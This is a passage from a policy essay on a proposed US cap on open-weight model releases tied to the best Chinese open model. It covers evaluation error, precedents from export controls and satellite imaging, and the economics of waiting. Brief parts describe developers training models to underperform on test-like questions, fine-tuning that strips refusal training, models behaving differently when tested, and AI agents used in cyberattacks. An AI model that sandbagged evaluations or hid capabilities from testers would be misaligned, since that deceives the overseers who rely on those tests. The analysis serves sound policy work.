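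Under a strict rule, the developer has to show that its model is no better than the reference model. At 95% confidence, its model would have to score about 7 points below the reference (1.645 × the standard error of 4.2 points). Under a lenient rule, the regulator has to show that the developer's model is better, so the model passes even if it leads by up to about 7 points.

| Rule | Candidate may score at most | Decision at 2 points above | Error the rule risks |
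| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 7 points below the reference | Block | Blocking a model that is no better |
| Scores at face value | The same as the reference | Block | Either error |
| Lenient | 7 points above the reference | Allow | Releasing a model that is better |

In this example, the strict rule has about a one-in-three chance of blocking a harmless model that only matches the foreign one, and the lenient rule has about a two-in-three chance of allowing the release of a stronger one. A blocked developer can ask for more tests or wait for the next foreign release, but a model can't be recalled once it is published. That seems to me a good reason to prefer the strict rule for dangerous abilities.

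A strict rule could hold American open models back considerably, though. An error of about 3 points is realistic on Epoch's index, where the 90% interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Requiring American open models to score 7 points below the best Chinese one could therefore create a gap almost as large as the 8 points by which open models trailed closed ones in the spring.

More testing narrows the range of doubtful cases. Using four times as many independent tasks would roughly halve the error. Giving both models the same tasks also helps, because some of the random variation then affects both scores alike. But even a broad set of tests may not show which of two models is more capable. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46, both at 95% confidence. The 51-point lead is smaller than the combined error, which is about 54 points if the errors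 are independent.

The published error may also be too small. On July 8 CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with an error of 0.9 points, but in the joint assessment two weeks later the score was 24%. The testers did not explain the change, which is larger than the candidate's lead in the example.

### Keeping the reference score current

Scores on a composite index can change even when the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points on July 17, but its score was 60 in August, and GLM-5.2 rose from 51 to 53. The difference between them hardly changed, going from 6 points to 7, so a regulator should score the candidate and the reference on the same version of the index and compare the difference.

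Faster evaluations are also less accurate. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 a week after its launch, but their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. CAISI took about three weeks to report on GLM-5.2, using a fuller set of tests. A regulator could set a cautious provisional k in the first week and raise it if later results justified it. It should avoid starting too high, because lowering k later would not undo the release of models that companies had already published.

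### Gaming the threshold

Developers usually want their models to score well, but under a relative cap, an American developer would want its own candidate to score low and the Chinese reference model to score high.

A developer that ran its own tests could easily get a low score. It could set a small token budget, withhold a helpful prompt, or count refusals as failures. It could also train the model to do badly on questions that look like a test, then publish an update that restored the ability. To prevent this, the regulator would need to run the tests itself, see the developer's best internal results, and treat later updates as new releases.

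A model that exceeds the cap can also pass if the developer tests it repeatedly. If the regulator takes scores at face value, a candidate that is really 4 points better than the reference, with the same errors as in the example, has about a 17% chance of passing one test. With five independent tests, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 61%. The regulator should combine the results of every attempt instead of accepting the one most favorable to the developer.

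The reference model's score may be too high even if nobody is trying to move the cap. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found a lag of eight months. A regulator who relied on those benchmarks would have set the cap about six months of progress too high. Similarly, Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

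An American company could push k up further by fine-tuning a Chinese model on benchmark-style questions and publishing the result. The regulator could not ignore every modified version, because some really are more capable and anyone can download them. Private tests are the best defence. CAISI also commits to its benchmarks in advance, so it can't choose them to suit the result.

The government may have its own reasons to prefer one result. When NIST announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Officials who wanted to report a large American lead would have a reason to score the Chinese reference low, which would tighten the cap on American open developers. Joint testing with the British institute, as was done for Kimi K3, would make such a bias harder to introduce.

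## Why releases that cannot be recalled favour a cap

The safety case for a relative cap has five premises:

1. Nobody can withdraw weights once a developer has published them.
2. Users can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into them.
3. People discover some of a model's dangers only after its release.
4. A developer that waits can therefore learn something useful before taking a step it can't undo.
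5. Once a rival has published an equally capable model, waiting prevents little harm, because anyone who wants the capability can already download it.

If all five hold, a country should set a cap with a margin of zero, holding back models stronger than its rival's best published model and allowing the release of the rest.

### Copies outlive the original

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse. But a determined user can still get a copy from someone who downloaded it earlier.

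The same thing happened in October 2026 with ARTEX, a free program that connects language models to hacking tools. Its developer withdrew the code because people were misusing it. Copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. People can copy a model's weights as freely as they can copy a program like ARTEX.

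Flaws in open-weight models are also hard to correct after release. The provider of a closed model can fix a problem for every user at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. A company that wrongly waits can therefore correct its mistake by releasing the model later, though it can't recover the lost time.

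Withers (2024) observed in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that old weights matter less as stronger ones appear. This eases worry about a country's general lead in AI, but it does much less to reduce a specific danger, since a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen could still do so after better models had come out.

### How long safeguards last

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds, not what it knows, so a little further training can bring the dangerous answers back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Newer models have not fared much better. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing, yet users have since published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed, according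 to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Some researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues find that these methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that modest retraining often recovers it. They also warn that the usual tests can overstate a safeguard's durability. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to, by fine-tuning it on ordinary data.

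Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because a user can't reactivate something the model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which such filtering was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. But the model may lose some useful abilities, and a user can still give it the missing information, for example by connecting it to a library of documents. Withers also worried that a government could train a published model on its own collection of software exploits.

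Chinese developers have started to reduce dangerous abilities in their own models. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent had cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training is a good compromise but no current method eliminates the risk.

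A cap based on dangerous abilities would reward filtering, since a filtered model would score lower and might pass. A model that has those abilities but refuses to use them should not pass.

### Dangers that appear late

Testers can miss a danger because the model behaves differently when tested, or because nobody has yet found a way to bring out a dangerous ability. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that without systematic tracking, people may notice that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

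There is less evidence for this premise than for the first two. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledged in July 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. A year earlier, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, had concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them. There is more evidence of misuse now, but it mostly concerns abilities that testers already knew about.

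Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 shows how a company can use a delay before publishing a model's weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Zhipu first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Some of them work for Zhipu, so this is partly the company's own account. Ding and Anderson add that Zhipu used the delay to warn organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

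### What waiting is worth

The economics of waiting comes from decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it when its future value is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The planners could postpone the road and still build it later, but they couldn't get the forest back after building it. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

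*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple two-period version. B₁ and B₂ are the net benefits in each period, 1 stands for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and θ is the unknown fact that the planners learn at the start of the second period. E is the average over the possible values of θ.

develop now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

wait and learn = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

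The maximum is inside the average because the planners choose after they know θ. Planners who ignored the chance to learn would instead pick whichever option looked better on average:

wait without learning = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Learning cannot make the planners worse off, so the second line is at least as large as the third. The difference between them is the option value.

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model. Suppose release yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but with probability 0.2 the model turns out to be dangerous and causes harm of 100.

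release now = 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 0

wait and learn = 0.8 × 10 = 8

If the developer waits, it gives up the first period's benefit but then releases the model only if it is safe. If it learned nothing while waiting, it would expect a second-period release to bring a benefit of 10 and harm of 20, so it would never release the model and would end up with 0. The 8 it expects from waiting is therefore entirely option value.

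Suppose a rival has already published an equal model, and a second release adds only a tenth of the harm. The other nine tenths don't depend on what the developer does, so they don't affect the comparison.

release now = 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 18

wait and learn = 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is still worth 8, because publishing a model known to be dangerous would bring a benefit of 10 and add harm of 10, for a net gain of zero. But waiting no longer has any option value, because the developer would also expect 10 − 2 = 8 from releasing in the second period without learning anything. The developer therefore loses 10 by delaying and gains nothing from the information.

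How much harm a second release adds is therefore crucial:

| Harm if the model is dangerous | Share that this release adds | Release now | Wait and learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | All of it | 0 | 8 |
| 100 | 60% | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 10% | 18 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 8 |

With harm of 100, releasing now is better whenever the release adds less than 60% of that harm. With harm of 1,000, adding even a tenth of the harm is as bad as being the only publisher in the first row. So a rival's release is a weaker excuse for releasing when the possible harm is very large, as it might be with biological weapons.

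### What the developer has to learn

Waiting helps only if it reveals the danger. Suppose tests catch half of all dangerous models and never flag a safe one. A model that passed would still have an 11% chance of being dangerous. Its expected harm of about 11 would exceed its benefit of 10, so the developer would not publish it and would have gained nothing by waiting.

The case for a cap also depends on whether the developer can learn without publishing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, contrast research on the medicinal uses of wild plants, which doesn't require clearing the land, with oil exploration, which requires drilling some wells. When only the irreversible step brings the information, the case for taking at least a small part of that step is stronger.

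A developer can learn a lot about an AI model by testing it and offering it as a closed service, but can't easily learn before releasing the weights what thousands of strangers will do with them. A rival's published model can provide some of that information, so a country that follows one step behind may learn from the leader's mistakes.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes this point about global warming, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more warming. An American developer that waits may likewise lose customers to Chinese models for good. These losses make waiting less attractive, but they would have to be large to outweigh the risk of a disaster.

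The option-value argument doesn't quite justify a cap. In the example, the developer waits for information about safety and publishes as soon as the model proves safe. Under a cap, it would have to wait for a foreign company to catch up, even if years of testing had found no danger. The foreign model's release would not be evidence that either model was safe. Irreversibility is a better argument for a safe harbour for models up to the rival's level, with a serious review for models above it, than for a cap. Anthropic's Dario Amodei would test capable models below that level too.

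### The harm that one more release adds

The fifth premise is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. OpenAI used this idea when deciding whether to publish gpt-oss. It trained the model for malicious tasks and compared it with others. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already open, did about as well. OpenAI concluded that its model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones and published it.

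In effect, OpenAI applied a relative cap to itself. But its comparison included closed models, and publishing an ability that only closed models have could add a great deal of harm. That is another reason for a national cap to count only published weights. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI set its own standard, without outside oversight, against a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

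The added harm depends on who might misuse the model. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* notes that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups rely more on open ones. An American release slightly above the Chinese level might therefore add little to what Chinese intelligence agencies already have, but be a real improvement for a criminal gang.

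Chinese developers could also gain from such a release. Withers argued in 2024 that countries with weaker models benefit most from other countries' weights, and that publication lets Chinese laboratories download models that American chip controls might have prevented them from training. He suggested that the United States could encourage the spread of models "near or slightly ahead of Chinese equivalents" but discourage the spread of its most advanced capabilities. This resembles a relative cap with a small positive margin, though Withers was more concerned with keeping rivals dependent on American technology than with accidents or crime.

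### What attackers have done with open models

The security firm CrowdStrike found that in October 2026 the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda used AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. A person set the goals and stepped in at important decisions, while agents running mostly on a DeepSeek model planned the attacks and chose the commands. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was able to operate inside nine organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

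The techniques were familiar, but one operator could now pursue more targets at once. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had seen a similar pattern by August. It found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing tasks to AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the whole increase.

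It is also unclear how much the attackers needed open weights. Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The group may have saved money by running models on its own servers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, but public accounts don't show whether it ran DeepSeek's model that way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker in a separate campaign used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 alongside two American models, Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude. The safeguards on closed models evidently didn't stop that attacker either.

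These cases give some support to the fifth premise. If an American company had published a model no better than DeepSeek's, Vapor Panda would probably have gained little from it. But a cap at the Chinese level would not have prevented any of these attacks, because the attackers used models that were already public.

### Small risks that add up

Judging each release only by the risk it adds can let the total risk grow large. Suppose a government accepts any release that raises the annual chance of a disaster by less than one percentage point. Ten releases that each add half a point would all pass, and together raise the chance by five points. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and recommends first setting a level of risk that society will tolerate.

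A cap with no margin avoids part of this problem. An American release that only matches a Chinese one doesn't raise the highest level of ability available to attackers, because the Chinese release has already raised it. If the margin is positive, each American release can raise that level further, and the increases accumulate.

Even with no margin, though, American companies could follow Chinese ones to any level of danger. A government could prevent this by adding an absolute cap. In the example, that cap would make sense if even a tenth of the harm exceeded the benefits. Otherwise it would deprive American developers of their benefits and prevent little harm, unless American restraint also persuaded China to hold back.

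### Equal scores and unequal dangers

TeamT5 says Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek even though Kimi K3 is more capable. DeepSeek's models are cheap to run and have weak safeguards against hacking. By August, TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers.

This is a serious problem for a cap based on scores alone. If Kimi K3 set the level, an American company could publish a model with the same hacking score that cost a tenth as much to run. The cap would allow it, but the release might give thousands of attackers an ability that only a few could afford before. In the example, the release might then add most of the harm instead of a tenth of it.

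The regulator could address this by testing at equal spending as well as equal tokens, and requiring a candidate to be no better than the published models at any budget a plausible attacker might have. Weak safeguards deserve less weight, since users can remove even strong ones, but safeguards still matter for people who lack the skill to remove them. That protection may be brief, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

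### Whether defenders gain more

Open models also help people protect their systems, and the industry letter of July 2026 argued that broad access strengthens defence. Amodei replied, in a piece published by Anthropic, that attackers were at least as likely as defenders to gain more.

The answer probably differs by field. A company can use AI to find and fix a flaw in its software within days, although many customers will be slow to install the update. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says that organisations can still detect and stop AI-assisted attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock. Defence looks harder in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

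So a regulator could reasonably allow a larger margin for hacking than for biology. In either field, a cap deprives defenders only of open models more capable than the rival's. This most affects defenders who can't send their data to an outside company, or who find, as Hugging Face did in July, that the safeguards on closed services block their work.

### Theft of closed weights

Holding a model back doesn't guarantee that it stays private. CrowdStrike reported in June 2026 that hackers linked to China were targeting the technology sector more than any other industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, though as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

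A cap would achieve little if theft were certain. Suppose instead there is a one-in-ten chance that someone steals and spreads a dangerous model while its developer is holding it back. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, which reduces the value of waiting from 8 to 6. That is still much better than releasing now, which is worth 0. A government that stole a model would also have good reasons to keep it secret, so the theft might help that government without giving the model to every criminal. The risk of theft is mainly a reason for better security, which a company that withholds dangerous weights needs with or without a cap.

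### Waiting for a first, limited harm

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that open-weight AI is sustainable in the long run but would not spend political effort on banning it now. He argues that the public resists paying to prevent a disaster and then reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. By this reasoning, campaigners should press for early action only where it would be too late to act on the lessons of the first harm.

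He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that test, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking does not, because although criminals might cause billions of dollars in damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. On bioterrorism, he notes that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed no one. He argues that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack would be enough for the government to ban everything.

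Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to get from the doubling to the thousandfold increase, the chance of no attempt in that year, and so no warning, is about 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

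That reply may be right about the politics, but it doesn't deal with irreversibility. A ban passed after the first attack would stop new releases but leave attackers with every model already published. If those models could enable a far worse attack, the warning would have come too late, even if the government reacted at once. Alexander's approach is fairly safe for hacking, where defenders can repair their systems after an attack. For biology, it is safe only if the first small attack comes before anyone publishes a model that could help with a large one.

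A relative cap would take less political effort than the ban Alexander has in mind, since it would hold back few American developers at first. But if a Chinese company were the first to publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the American cap would not prevent that release, and would rise to that model's level.

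## Earlier controls tied to what others already offer

For decades, the United States has set limits on its own companies based on what foreign companies sell. It has done this for industrial machinery, computers, satellite images and, since 2025, AI models. In some of these cases, an official had to determine that foreign products had caught up before the limit could change, so the limit could lag years behind the products.

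### Foreign availability in export law

US export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends a sensitive product abroad. Under the principle of foreign availability, a control is pointless if the buyer can get an equally good product from another country, because refusing the licence loses the company a sale and denies the buyer very little.

Under the U.S. *Export Administration Act of 1979*, the President could not control exports of goods that were available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and of comparable quality, unless there was evidence that dropping the control would harm national security or foreign policy.

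For national security controls, the Secretary of Commerce had to review foreign supply continuously. If a foreign product was good enough and plentiful enough to make the licence requirement ineffective, the Secretary had to drop the requirement for as long as the product stayed available. Each finding had to be in writing and rest on reliable evidence, such as a physical examination, expert opinion or intelligence, rather than on an exporter's uncorroborated word. If the President kept a control despite foreign availability, the Secretary had to publish the reasons and the estimated economic impact, and the President had to start negotiations to end the foreign supply.

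According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, Commerce used four criteria in the 1980s. The foreign product had to be comparable in quality, available to at least one target country, of non-American origin, and available in large enough quantities to meet the Soviet bloc's military needs. The control could therefore stay if a foreign factory made a machine as good as the American one but made too few to meet those needs.

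A leading Chinese open model would easily pass the tests of quantity and access, since anyone can download it. Its origin might be disputed if its developer had distilled it from an American model. Otherwise the argument would be about whether its quality is comparable, which is the problem of measuring c and k.

The 1979 Act also offered a way to relax controls without studying foreign products. Each year, Commerce could raise the performance level at which a product needed a licence, and products below the new level would come off the list unless another agency objected and the Secretary agreed. Such a timetable takes little work to run, but someone has to guess how fast the technology will improve.

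Congress replaced most of the 1979 Act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The new statute keeps foreign availability mainly as a statement of policy that controls imposed by one country alone on widely available items are generally less effective. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contains the older criteria. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs its export controls, still cites the 1979 Act as its authority for foreign availability assessments.

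Few exporters seem to ask for a foreign availability assessment. The paperwork estimate in BIS's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* assumed two respondents, each spending 255 hours on a response. That is more than six weeks of full-time work before officials begin their own assessment. By comparison, the best Chinese open model changed from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 in about a month.

### Encryption in the 1990s

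*The Export Administration Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) lists encryption among the most controversial exports. Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker with no better method has to try them one by one.

For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. They could sell 128-bit products in the United States. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours, using about 250 networked computers.

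Foreign companies were free to sell stronger encryption products. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Buyers could also keep using American software, because a free Australian program called Fortify upgraded the export version of Netscape's web browser to full-strength encryption.

The foreign-availability test should have ended the 40-bit limit, but the government never applied it. Until 1996 the State Department controlled most strong encryption as a munition, under a law without such a test. President Bill Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, where the test would have applied, but set the test aside in the same executive order. The stated reason was that officials could not discuss foreign products in public without revealing classified information. The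 limit then changed only when the government chose to change it, regardless of what was available abroad.

The United States loosened its limits on encryption exports slowly. From the start of 1997, companies could export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys, a condition the government dropped in 1998. In July of that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000, the Commerce Department allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review.

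The limit may still have served its purpose for longer than one would guess from the number of foreign products. Most people use whatever security their software comes with, so weak keys in popular American programs probably made eavesdropping easier even when users could download strong alternatives. Similarly, even if a Chinese AI model equaled an American one on every test, some of the people who would misuse the American model might never bother with the Chinese one.

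The limit also continued to make Americans less secure after the government abandoned it. In 2015, fifteen years later, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

### Satellite pictures of Israel

The closest precedent for a relative cap is the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996. The Commerce Department licenses private American imaging satellites. Under the amendment, an agency may license satellite images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources (quoted in Brothers 2020). In the formula used for the American proposal, this limit is c ≤ k with a margin of zero.

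The amendment doesn't specify whether the commercial sources must be foreign, but officials have interpreted it that way. If American companies had counted, a single American sale above the foreign level would have raised the limit for all American companies.

In 1998 officials set the limit at a ground sample distance of 2 metres, meaning that each pixel covers a patch of ground 2 metres wide. NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* reports a review in October 2018, but the limit was still 2 metres when Brothers gave the briefing in June 2020. By then foreign companies had been selling much sharper pictures for years. The first French Pléiades satellite, launched in December 2011, produced half-metre images.

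In July 2020 the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) lowered the limit from 2 metres per pixel to 0.4 metres. A car that covers about two pixels at 2 metres covers about 50 at 0.4 metres. The earlier limit had stood for 22 years, and for roughly the last eight, foreign products were about four times as sharp as the law allowed American ones to be.

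The standard of proof may explain part of the delay. Commerce found that 0.4-metre images were "readily and consistently available" from foreign sellers, which takes much more evidence than showing that one seller had once offered such an image. This standard guards against relaxing the limit on weak evidence. But the amendment did not require officials to check availability on a fixed schedule, and people who wanted sharper images had to press for a change. Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, describes a campaign by two archaeologists whose work on endangered sites depended on satellite images.

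A cap on AI models could get stuck in the same way if k rose only when an agency published a finding and the agency had no deadline. A delay of eight years would be far too long in AI, and even eight months would be longer than most estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the American frontier.

### Sorting satellites into tiers

NOAA (2020) published the general licensing rule for American imaging satellites in May, and it took effect that July. The rule sorts systems into three tiers according to who else can supply substantially the same data.

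| Tier | Who else supplies comparable data | What the government may require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sources outside American regulation, such as foreign companies | Only basic conditions |
| 2 | Only other companies with American licences | Also temporary limits on imaging, for example in a crisis |
| 3 | Nobody | Also temporary conditions on the new capability, for up to three years in all |

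In this scheme, a company with a new capability can launch its satellite. For a limited period, the government can restrict how the company uses it. The restrictions then expire even if no foreign rival has caught up.

NOAA's limits on the resolution of satellite imagery seem to have run out, except the one for Israel. Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* reports that NOAA lifted the others in August 2023, about three years after the rule took effect. The limit for Israel stayed at 0.4 metres because it depends on what foreign sellers offer and has no end date.

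Under a cap on open models, an expiry date would spare a developer from waiting years for a foreign company to catch up with a model that had already proved safe. A government could delay the release of a model more capable than China's open models for six months of testing, for example, and then have to either show that it is dangerous or allow its release. But if a satellite's pictures cause trouble after the conditions lapse, the government can still order the company to stop taking them, whereas it can't stop people from using a model that has already been published.

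### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published a rule that used open models as the benchmark for controlling closed ones. The AI Diffusion Rule mostly concerned exports of AI chips, but it also added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the export-control list as entry 4E091. The entry in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* covers models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training. According to the National Law Review, officials would presume approval for a short list of favoured countries and denial for all others.

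The entry does not control any published weights, following the general principle that American export regulations do not cover published technology. It also does not control a closed model if training it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. The regulators defined the best published model as "the most advanced artificial intelligence model" that anyone had published, and a matching model as one that is as capable "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".

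If C is the number of operations behind a closed model, and N is the number needed to match the best open model, the rule controls the closed model when

C ≥ max(10²⁶, N).

N can rise but is not supposed to fall. The entry specifies that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that a company whose model is exempt one year doesn't find it controlled the next. A made-up sequence shows how open releases would move the line:

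| Event | Operations needed to match the best open model | Line for closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| A developer publishes a much stronger model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| New methods halve the cost of matching it | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| A developer publishes a still stronger model | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

In the third row, after the new methods arrive, a company could train a closed model with 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice what it would need to match the best open model, and still be exempt. The rule was meant to exempt closed models that were no better than open ones, but because it measured models by compute, it would gradually have exempted some that were better.

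As of early 2026, open releases had probably not moved the line. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of that winter, with well under a tenth of 10²⁶ operations. If Moonshot's methods are public, N was no higher than that, and the line stayed at the fixed threshold.

Under the rule, companies could classify their own models using guidance from BIS, or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), if any had been published. Otherwise, they could ask BIS for a ruling. The open-weight model used for comparison could come from any country, so a Chinese release could have allowed an American company to export its closed weights.

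The cap discussed in July 2026 would limit the open release of weights, but this rule exempted it. A company might have needed a licence to send weights to a single customer in India but not to post them online for anyone in the world to download. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the security conditions for data centres abroad, which end with a similar exemption for intentional publication. A company could have escaped the control by publishing its model, though few would give away their most valuable product to avoid applying for a licence.

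On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished the rulemaking needed to remove it, though people often describe it as already rescinded.

BIS had tried to take that step. It sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Entry 4E091, a dormant control that already compares American models with the best open ones, was still on the control list on August 12. The law firm Pillsbury warns that companies may face some legal exposure because the government has five years to pursue violations.

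### Competitor clauses in company policies

AI companies have written similar tests for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires before releasing a model that has them. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax those requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

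Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. The company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, it would also acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 mattered more for open weights, because Meta was then the best-known American publisher of them. The framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only repeated what others had already made possible would not reach that level, so each dangerous release by a competitor could have made Meta's next release easier to approve.

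Like a relative cap, these clauses rest on marginal risk, but they let the company make the comparison itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Under the 1979 Act, an exporter's uncorroborated claims about foreign products were not sufficient evidence, and the same rule would be sensible here. OpenAI's duty to announce any change partly substitutes for corroboration, since outsiders can at least dispute the comparison.

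OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor also has no equivalent in most national schemes. It works like a negative margin and stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because only the one with stronger safeguards may relax them, and it must stop before it reaches the other's level. The least careful developer therefore sets the floor. If a competitor had no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own, as long as it judged the added risk to be small.

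### What a government can take back

Most of these controls governed ongoing sales. The 1979 Act required the Secretary of Commerce to cut off further exports to a buyer who had diverted American goods to significant military use, even if the buyer could get the same goods elsewhere. If a foreign supplier stopped selling, the government could reinstate the licence requirement. A satellite company's customers keep the pictures they have bought, but the government can stop the sale of new ones, which customers need to see what has changed.

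The same is true of closed AI models, as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed. A company that relaxes a hosted model's safeguards under a competitor clause can tighten them again the next day.

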